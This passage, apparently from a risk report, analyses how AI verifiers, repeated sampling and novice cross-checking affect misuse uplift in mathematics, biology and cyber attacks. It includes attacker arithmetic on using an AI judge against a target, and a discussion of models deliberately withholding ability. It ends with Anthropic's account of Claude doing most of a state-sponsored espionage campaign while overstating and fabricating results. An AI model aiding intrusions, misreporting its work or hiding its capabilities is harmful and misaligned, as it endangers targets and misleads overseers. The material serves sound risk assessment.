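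The verifier passed answers to 212 of the problems. A team of mostly non-specialists quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Some of those 13 relied on solutions already in the literature.

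31.5% of the approved answers were correct on a loose standard and 6.5% on a strict one. The true-accept rate is unknown because the team did not grade the answers that the verifier rejected, but at least 13 of the 700 problems, or 1.9%, had a useful answer. The verifier multiplied the odds that an answer was useful by at most about 3.7, the figure if none of the rejected answers were useful. Part of that improvement may have come from favouring easier problems, as with the judge of software repairs.

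On the loose standard, the verifier accepted flawed answers to at least 21% of the problems for which it had no correct answer. Aletheia revises its answers as it goes, so the verifier may have checked several flawed answers to the same problem. The false-accept rate per attempt could therefore be lower than this rate per problem.

Most of the 50 correct but useless answers came from misread terms. The database explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so it often chose a legitimate reading that made the problem trivial. In other cases the published statement was faulty. A formal proof checker wouldn't have caught these errors, because the proofs were valid but answered the wrong questions. A misuser who could state the goal precisely would avoid many such failures, so 31.5% is the fairer figure for that person. A novice often can't do this, because knowing which details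 to specify takes expertise.

The human verdicts were also somewhat uncertain. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to one problem. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard" theorems without naming them. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the paper uses a different answer to that problem.

### Newer results from research mathematics

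Later tests suggest that a strict judge can do better. *LemmaBench* (2026) gave models 240 research-level lemmas, the smaller results on which theorems rest. An LLM judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model that wrote them. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83%. If a judge accepts 10% of proofs and a quarter of those are wrong, it has accepted about 3% of the wrong proofs. That false-accept rate would be much lower than for most verifiers in *Hard2Verify*, although the experts saw only 10 to 20 proofs per model. Again, they did not review the rejected proofs, so the judge may have rejected many correct ones.

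If 2% of a model's proofs were correct, even a judge that accepted every correct proof and only 3% of the wrong ones would accept a set of proofs of which about 40% were correct.

In early 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own unpublished research under the name First Proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the group did not grade the answers to this first set. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. AI systems can now produce a substantial number of correct research-level proofs, but these counts still depended on specialists to judge the solutions.

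Of two proofs Aletheia wrote for one of these problems, one was valid and the other contained a well-hidden error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting the flawed proof, because counterexamples were scarce on the web and outside the model's knowledge. GPT-5.4 was also liable to object to an assumption that specialists make without stating it. To test whether their checking agent could find the real error, the researchers wrote the assumption into the text by hand and removed a second proof that depended on the first, which only someone who already understood the problem could have done.

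Writing proofs has also become much faster than checking them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced by attempting about 4,000 problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

### Finding errors in published papers

Scientific papers are closer to laboratory plans because they report materials, measurements and methods as well as reasoning. A verifier usually checks a paper by listing errors, so researchers measure its recall, the share of known errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

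Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested models on SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21.1% of these errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list, which meant three or four false alarms per paper. Son and colleagues counted every unlisted error as a false alarm, although their case studies suggested that few of these were real errors. Models also rarely found the same errors when they read a paper again. Over four readings, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, but a user without expertise would have had to pick them out from a much longer list of mistaken complaints.

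The average combines very different detection rates for different kinds of error. Over four readings, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 was far worse on the equations but found 44.4% of the duplicates. Using GPT-4.1 as well would have caught duplicated images that more readings by o3 could not.

Models have improved since then. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, apparently with one call per paper. Part of the apparent jump from o3's 21% comes from leaving out images and other kinds of error, on which o3 had done badly. Progress is also uneven across models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics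 and machine learning, and the detection rates of three frontier models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. A misuser who picked the wrong model would have a far worse checker, with no obvious sign that it was worse.

High recall is weak evidence that a model can detect errors if it reports them in everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and gpt-oss-120B reported them in over 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals. By contrast, gpt-oss-120B had accepted 88% of correct contest answers. The prompts and materials differed, but this is a further reason not to assume that a judge's error rates in one field apply in another.

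*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had language models and experts assess published research on microbes and cancer. The models' ratings of the strength of the evidence were mostly within one level of the experts' consensus. The models differed more from the experts when listing a study's limitations. Three experts tended to raise different, complementary points, whereas the models tended to repeat one another. A panel of models would therefore probably notice fewer limitations than a panel of experts of the same size, even if each model were as good as each expert. The paper compared the models' assessments with expert opinion, and nobody reran the studies to see which was right.

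### Research that its first authors rejected

All of these verifiers judged finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could use AI reviews to improve its own work. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and access to specialised processors for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

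The agents could request reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI tools. In fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A misuser whose judges disagree is similarly tempted to believe the favourable one.

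The copy's fifteen rejections were correct, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. The experiment did not measure how often the copy would accept a good paper. The content of the reviews is somewhat better evidence of its judgment, because they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. However, the reviews listed fatal objections next to minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the study. Finding a fault was therefore not enough to fix it, whereas in the contest proofs a list of errors often led to a better answer.

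The sample is tiny. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions to compare them with. Each paper received only one set of scores, so agreement between graders can't be measured. Experts often disagree about research. When NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. However, scores this low are less likely to depend on the choice of reviewer. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of the failures.

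In one event especially relevant to laboratory work, the first AI reviews of a paper in the project asked for stronger experiments, and the agent ran them. One experiment compared the paper's method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A reviewer could tell from the text that the comparison was missing, but someone had to run the experiment to learn the result.

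### From proofs to laboratory plans

A proof contains almost everything needed to judge it. A reader who knows the definitions and standard theorems can follow each step, and no later event can make a valid proof fail. Even so, Aletheia's verifier made mistakes about conventions the text left out. A laboratory plan leaves out far more. Whether it works may depend on how a particular batch of material behaves, how a machine is set up or how a skilled person handles a delicate step, and some of this may never have been written down.

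A reader can spot some errors in such a plan on the page, such as quantities that don't add up, a missing control or a step that contradicts an earlier one. Judging by the results above, current models could probably catch many of these. Other errors appear only when someone carries out the plan. SPOT contains almost no evidence about them, because Son and colleagues removed every error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. Of the 91 errors they kept, three concerned the identity of a material and two the set-up of an experiment.

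The proportion of the two kinds of error limits what any reader can achieve:

chance a plan works = chance it has no visible error × chance it works if it has none

A perfect reader can raise the user's chance of success only as far as the last term, the share of plans without visible errors that work. Suppose 2% of a model's plans work. If 4% of the plans have no visible errors and half of those work, a perfect reader raises the success rate to 50%. If half have no visible errors and 4% of those work, the limit is 4%, as in the earlier example of a model that checks its arithmetic but not its facts. Tests on proofs can't distinguish these cases, because nearly every error in a proof is visible.

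The comparison with proofs may be too pessimistic. Manuals and troubleshooting guides contain a great deal of practical knowledge, and a model that has learned it might flag a problem that a novice would discover only by failing. Practical work can also succeed despite flaws that would invalidate a proof.

A verifier for laboratory plans would be harder to train than one for mathematics. DeepSeek's verifier improved because mathematicians could mark its training examples by reading them, whereas marking an equivalent set of laboratory plans would require results from the bench. A misuser also could not have a model run the missing experiment on rented computers, as the research agents did.

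None of these tests had anyone carry out a laboratory plan that an AI judge had approved, so they provide no true- or false-accept rate for such plans. Like the models, experts who grade written plans may pass one that would fail at the bench, and an LLM judge that agreed with them perfectly would pass it too.

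## Trials in which novices had several models to consult

Anyone with access to several AI models can ask one to check another's answers. Two trials published in February 2026 gave people with little or no biology training this option, one for tasks at a computer and the other for work in a laboratory. Both measured uplift, which is how much better people perform with access to a model than with other resources such as the internet.

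### Biology tasks at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long coding task, either with models or without. Assisted participants could switch freely between leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and could also use a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. Unassisted participants could search the web but not use AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

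Assistance raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, that assisted novices were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its unassisted level. The two measures differ much more when unassisted accuracy is higher. From 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

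The gain also depended on the task. On one long virology task, assisted novices scored slightly lower than unassisted ones (0.534 against 0.582, a difference chance could explain). Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right source.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models to consult. On a test of molecular biology, the model scored 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Novices would have done much better on these tests if they had copied the best model's answers.

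The comparison makes the novices look worse than they were, for two reasons. They didn't know in advance which model was best. And the molecular biology test required them to pick out every correct statement from a list, so changing one item in a model's correct answer made the whole answer wrong. Even so, the novices mostly made the models' answers less accurate on these tests, which counts against the assumption that a person adds judgment to a model's output.

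The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the back-and-forth between person and model. The evidence for this is weak, because the trial used only 18 of these questions, with about one participant per question. A few participants also found questions from the test posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

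### What cross-checking added

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label participants' written notes. By its labels, participants tried to verify a model's output in 83.1% of assisted cases and expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust in 51.9%.

Neither figure counts people who used one model to check another. The first covers checks against any source, including web searches and databases, and both depend on what participants chose to write down. They also aren't shares of the 57 participants, since 83.1% isn't a possible share of 57 or fewer people. All the published shares for the assisted condition fit a total of 77, so a case is probably one person's work on one set of tests. The labels are also noisy, since "LLM refusal" appears in 22% of the unassisted cases, in which participants had no model that could refuse them.

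The trial can't show whether cross-checking helped. Zhang and colleagues varied access to the whole collection of models, and no group was limited to one model or required to accept the first answer. People who cross-checked may have been more careful than the others, or they may have had harder questions. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits how well the models scored on their own. But people may have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models.

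Participants' accounts show how cross-checking can both help and mislead. One noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a laboratory troubleshooting question and looked elsewhere to settle it. Another reported not feeling stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers. The contradiction meant that at least one model was wrong, but the agreement was much weaker evidence that the models were right, because different models often make the same mistakes.

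Zhang and colleagues also estimate that access to models raised the share of responses in which a participant corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. They suggest that such corrections may explain more of the uplift than explanations or information-gathering do. That would support the view that AI can help with checking, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with their simpler counts, in which only 17% of assisted cases and 10% of unassisted ones contained such a correction. The confidence interval, from 6 to 67 points, is also too wide for the estimate to be reliable.

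Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100, and assisted novices mostly gave ratings near the top. When they claimed full confidence, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for unassisted novices. Models therefore made novices' certainty somewhat more reliable, but a misuser who acted only when completely certain would still have been wrong more often than right. On a task that the model solves 2% of the time, complete certainty would probably be a much weaker sign that an answer was right.

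### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistance carries over to practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone, with harmless materials, on five laboratory tasks that together model a procedure with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without safety classifiers. The rest had only the internet.

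The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 assisted participants did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 others (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The assisted group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

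Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis added after the trial. They estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped modestly, but the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The trial does count against uplift in the laboratory as large as on the computer-based tests. If the odds ratio of 4.16 had applied to the internet group's 6.6%, about 23% of the assisted group, or 17 or 18 people, would have finished the core tasks. Only four did. The two trials used different tasks and different people, so the results don't conflict, but a forecast of laboratory success based on the computer-based figure would probably be too high.

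These participants also had an advantage over a user who must rely on a single answer. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed and check their work against laboratory results, which on one task came back within a day of sending off samples. Yet about 94% of them failed to finish. Reliable feedback was not enough, because each failure used up several of their limited sessions and knowing that an attempt had failed didn't teach them how to handle cells.

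One task, choosing materials, was closer to the problem an AI verifier might solve. Participants had to decide which items to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assisted participants submitted their first requests sooner, but the two groups reached correct requests at similar rates. In the chat logs, the models often recommended the wrong items.

All of these results come from models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate and note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors of the kind that spoiled the material requests.

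### Failing to recognise errors, or asking badly

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between models' test scores and novices' results. One is that novices cannot tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete and don't know what to ask next, which is also the premise of the small sampling budget. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and can discard bad suggestions, so high scores on those tests may indicate how much a model would help an expert. The material requests fit this explanation well, since participants often acted on the models' mistakes.

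The rival explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that the participants failed to get good answers from the models. They had only four hours of training in using models. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a practical problem. If this explanation is right, the participants mostly never saw the correct answers, so recognising them was not the obstacle.

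Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, but this is at most weak evidence against poor elicitation. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and the amount of text a person generates is a poor measure of how well they question a model. Hong and colleagues conclude that using the models well may require skills the participants lacked.

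The gap between assisted novices and models alone in the computer-based trial could have arisen because novices saw the right answer and changed it, or because they asked vague questions and never saw it. Researchers could use chat logs to count how often a participant chose something else after a model gave the right answer, and how often no model gave it.

A good AI judge can point out a correct answer that the novice has overlooked, but only if the models have produced one. A system that also rewrites the question, drafts an answer and revises it could address both overlooked and missing answers, as the automated pipelines for contest proofs did. But neither problem fully explains the shortfall in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube more often than any single model as their most helpful resource, which suggests that many participants needed to see how the manual work is done.

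### Laypeople as judges of AI answers

Other experiments, outside biology, isolate how well ordinary people judge what a model tells them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that people favour information that supports what they already believe. Someone who believes a model is usually right may read everything it writes as further evidence that it is right this time.

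In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and an invented language. They first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, for as long as they liked. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it. They chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer.

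Participants lost the four points because they rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong, but rejected a right answer in about 100 other cases. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model itself changed to the right answer during the conversation, so participants detected errors on their own even less often than the count suggests. In 40 of the other 52, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its responses to different questions. These methods will work less well on newer models if those models' wrong answers are more consistent.

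Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. This made them less likely to move towards the model's answer and more accurate when the model was wrong, but their final accuracy overall (73%) was not significantly higher than that of the other participants (69%). A misuser could easily ask for arguments on both sides, and these results suggest that doing so would reduce confirmation bias a little without making the person a good judge.

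In the second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

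These findings fit a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and usually worse than the AI when it was the stronger of the two. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and found that its participants had probably done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works for an expert, who knows much of the material, but a novice has few answers to contribute.

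Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) tested whether people judge a model's answers better when they can see how unsure it is. They showed 192 laypeople fixed answers, half of them wrong, to eight hard medical questions. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on each uncertain word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

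The display changed people's behaviour without making them more accurate. Word-by-word shading made them agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty, and followed fewer links. They searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. But accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

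With the results of both papers, we can treat laypeople as verifiers and count an answer as accepted when the person's final answer matched the model's. The last column applies the same acceptance rates to a model that is right 2% of the time.

| Study and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio of the two rates | Precision ceiling at a 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
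| Recchia and colleagues, after a conversation | 82% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 1.6 | 3.1% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 1.5 | 3.1% |

On these figures, a layperson who judges answers unaided gains almost nothing from being able to sample many of them. The figures come from two-choice questions on which the model was right at least half the time, and people might be more suspicious of a model that had repeatedly given them wrong answers. The assisted novices in the laboratory trial did lose confidence in the models over the eight weeks, but general distrust of a model does little to help someone pick out its rare correct answers.

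### When people don't follow the verdict

An AI judge could be a much better verifier than any of these people, but its verdicts help only if the user acts on them. The earlier judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives the user of the 2% model a 15.5% chance of success if the user picks an accepted answer. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge rejects 884, and only 2 of those are right. A user who prefers one of the rejected answers and tries it succeeds about 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% for picking at random without a judge.

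Someone who follows the judge half the time and otherwise picks at random from all 1,000 attempts succeeds 8.8% of the time, so inconsistent use loses about half of the benefit.

Users can also harmlessly overrule the judge by discarding some of the answers it has accepted. If a user's own judgment is slightly informative, like that of the participants who questioned GPT-3.5, this raises the success rate from 15.5% to about 19%, as long as the user's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The only drawback is that the user has to draw more attempts. The danger is in acting on an answer the judge has rejected, which people are prone to do when they feel more confident in their own conclusions than in an AI's. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants rated their confidence in their own answers at about 4.1 out of 5 and in the model's at about 3.5.

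The opposite mistake, trusting a bad judge too readily, harms the user less than one might expect. A person who always follows a judge does exactly as well as the judge's error rates allow, even when those are poor. The extra harm comes from giving up other checks. People may end up worse off if an AI verdict stops them from looking up an answer they could easily have confirmed elsewhere, as could happen with the step-by-step scores. Trusting the judge is less risky for a novice whose question no accessible source can settle.

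All of these limits come from leaving the choice to a person. If software samples the answers, applies the judge and shows the user only the answer it selects, the user's confirmation bias, misplaced confidence and inconsistent use cannot affect the selection. Neither trial included a group that worked this way. The novices talked to the models and chose the answers themselves, so their results are poor evidence about what a novice could get from an automated system.

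Automating the choice does not raise the limit on the judge's precision. The user must still describe the task correctly and carry out the answer. At a computer, carrying it out may only require copying text, but in a laboratory the user may misread an instruction, improvise when something looks wrong or lack the necessary skill, so the user's limitations can still affect the result after an answer has been selected.

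### Misleading answers as a deterrent

Zhang and colleagues remark that plausible but wrong answers may deter misusers better than refusals. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined person looks for help elsewhere, whereas a misleading answer can make them more confident while they pursue something that will never work.

They call this an observation, and the trial did not test it directly, because they did not assign participants to receive refusals or misleading answers. The trial also included few cases in which refusals got in people's way. Participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards in 89.6% of the 77 assisted cases, which leaves about eight in which they did.

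The idea is plausible for a person working unaided. Laypeople accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the experiments above, and the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers despite their research. A misuser in that position could lose weeks to a convincing error, especially one that only a laboratory test would reveal.

But misleading answers deter users only while those users cannot check them. Once a reliable verifier rejects a misleading answer, the user knows that it is worthless, and it deters no better than a refusal. The case for a small sampling budget also depends on users being unable to check answers. If a developer argues that its model rarely helps novices and also relies on misleading answers to stop them, the two protections are not independent, because better AI verification could weaken both at once.

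How much it would weaken them depends on the task. Current AI judges may struggle with claims that only a practical test can settle, and a deliberately misleading answer could be harder to detect than an ordinary mistake. A judge's false-accept rate on accidental errors may therefore understate its rate on deliberate ones. None of these studies measured how well an AI judge, or a novice with one, detects answers that a model has made wrong on purpose.

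The policy would also harm people with legitimate reasons to ask. A developer that mistook a researcher or a doctor for an attacker would give them false information without warning, and more convincing answers would be more dangerous. If the developer mistakenly refused instead, the person asking would at least know they needed another source.

Deliberately wrong answers would also make evaluations harder to interpret. If a model knows the right answer but has learned to withhold it, a low success rate measures the safeguard rather than the model's ability. An evaluator could not use that rate to show that the model is incapable, because the ability would remain if the safeguard failed.

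## Cyber evaluations and observed misuse, where the target system does much of the checking

Attackers can usually tell whether they got into a system, so they can benefit from many attempts without an AI judge. Cyber evaluations therefore show roughly how much a large sampling budget helps a user who has almost no verification gap.

### What attackers gain when success is obvious

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that attackers benefit from persistence because they can usually tell easily when an attack has worked, and a success can make up for many failures. The Princeton-led team tested this on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and got no help from people or stronger models.

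On 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students, the agent succeeded 58% of the time with a single attempt. The team then allowed it eight hours of computing, costing less than $36, on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The success rate rose to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Much of that gain comes from comparing one attempt with several perfectly checked ones, so it measures how much repeated attempts help a model that is already fairly capable.

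The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. This beat the same number of fresh attempts and needed only one extra call to the model each time. In Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, details about an error rarely helped more than starting again. The results probably differ because the record of a failed cyber attempt includes the target's responses, which give the model evidence of what went wrong. Pass@k assumes that the model's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it is not an upper limit on what k attempts can achieve.

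Reliable verdicts can also be used to select training data. Wei and colleagues ran the agent on 54 practice challenges and trained the model on the 33 successful runs, which improved its results on the test challenges. Training for longer made its attempts more alike and lowered pass@k for large k, as Song and colleagues had found when they trained models on answers the models themselves had approved.

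Repeated attempts require a target that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on their own computer. A live system may record failures and block further attempts. Wei and colleagues therefore allow the attacker only one try against live systems, and conclude that a small budget is much more dangerous when the target can be reset.

They also say that cyber tasks inherently have perfect verifiers. This is true of contests where software confirms that a contestant has found the hidden text, but less true when an attacker is looking for valuable information, because getting into a system doesn't show whether the information there is valuable.

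### Larger budgets, with and without feedback

A user can also let a model work longer on each attempt. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests of this, run with Irregular, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, on each attempt. They could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so many criminals could afford several. AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

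AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, measures the effect by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Some tasks no longer require the larger budget. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber challenges.

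In AISI's cyber tests, the agent learned when it had succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps on five other benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

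| Benchmark | Points gained after the first answer, without feedback | Points gained with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Only the differences on the first two benchmarks were statistically significant. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time, and feedback roughly doubled that. Without feedback, nearly every run ended with the model repeating an answer.

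Even the results without feedback overstate what an unaided user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer in it was correct, including one the model later replaced. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models could run code and kept their correct repairs. A small pilot suggested that an LLM choosing among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, which is promising for AI verifiers but very preliminary.

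McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget into ten separate runs. This raised the chance that at least one run succeeded by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where models could use tools and test their work. So the gains were largest where a user would have the most trouble telling which run had succeeded.

A graph of success against budget means different things in different fields. For a cyber task on a resettable target, it is close to what an attacker would achieve. For a medical or scientific question, it shows coverage, and a user who can't check the answers may get much less. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where outside verifiers exist, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. They had no cyber runs without feedback, so their results don't show how much of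 the gain in cyber tests depends on feedback.

### Cost per success and its blind spots

Success rates also leave out money. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, argue that evaluations of security agents should take cost into account, because success under a generous budget gives an incomplete picture. Irregular's expected cost per success, which counts the failed runs too, does this. Here is an invented example in which an evaluator tries three spending limits:

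| Average cost of a run | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2% | $500 |
| $5 | 2% | $250 |
| $20 | 5% | $400 |

The longest runs succeed most often, but the $5 runs cost the least per success. In their tests on difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose as runs got longer. Very short runs rarely finish the task, while very long ones spend money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

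If a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 is much better evidence of inability than failing after $2. Even an expensive failure is evidence only about the version tested. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two simulated networks, in tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version completed both networks.

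Cost per success is misleading when nobody can reliably recognise a success. Suppose the $5 agent reports success in every run that works and in 10% of those that don't. In 100 runs costing $500, it reports about 12 successes, of which 2 are real. An evaluator who believed the reports would calculate a cost of $42 per success instead of $250. If a person has to check each report at a cost of $50, the true cost per success rises to about $545. If the target system's response shows whether each report is true, checking costs almost nothing and the figure stays near $250.

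The metric also ignores what happens when a failure alerts the defender. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of closing off the target for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This is the precision ceiling for a verifier that accepts every correct answer, with the detection rate d in place of the false-accept rate f. If p is 2% and d is 10%, the attacker has a 17% chance of getting in before the defender shuts them out.

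The expected cost per success is still $250, whatever the value of d. The attacker spends about $42 on each target and needs about six targets per success, provided that detection by one target doesn't alert the others. The $250 figure is the right one for a criminal who will take any victim, but it is nearly useless to someone who needs to get into one particular system, because they have an 83% chance of failing however much they are willing to spend.

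An AI judge could help this second attacker if they can prepare an attempt in full before it reaches the target. Screening attempts with the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, would raise the chance of getting in from 17% to 65%. So the claim that attackers don't need AI verifiers holds only when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. An attacker with an accurate copy of the target could do better still by testing attempts on the copy.

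### False reports in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The company estimates that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

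Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it reported public information as critical discoveries. According to Anthropic, every result Claude claimed therefore needed careful validation, which remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

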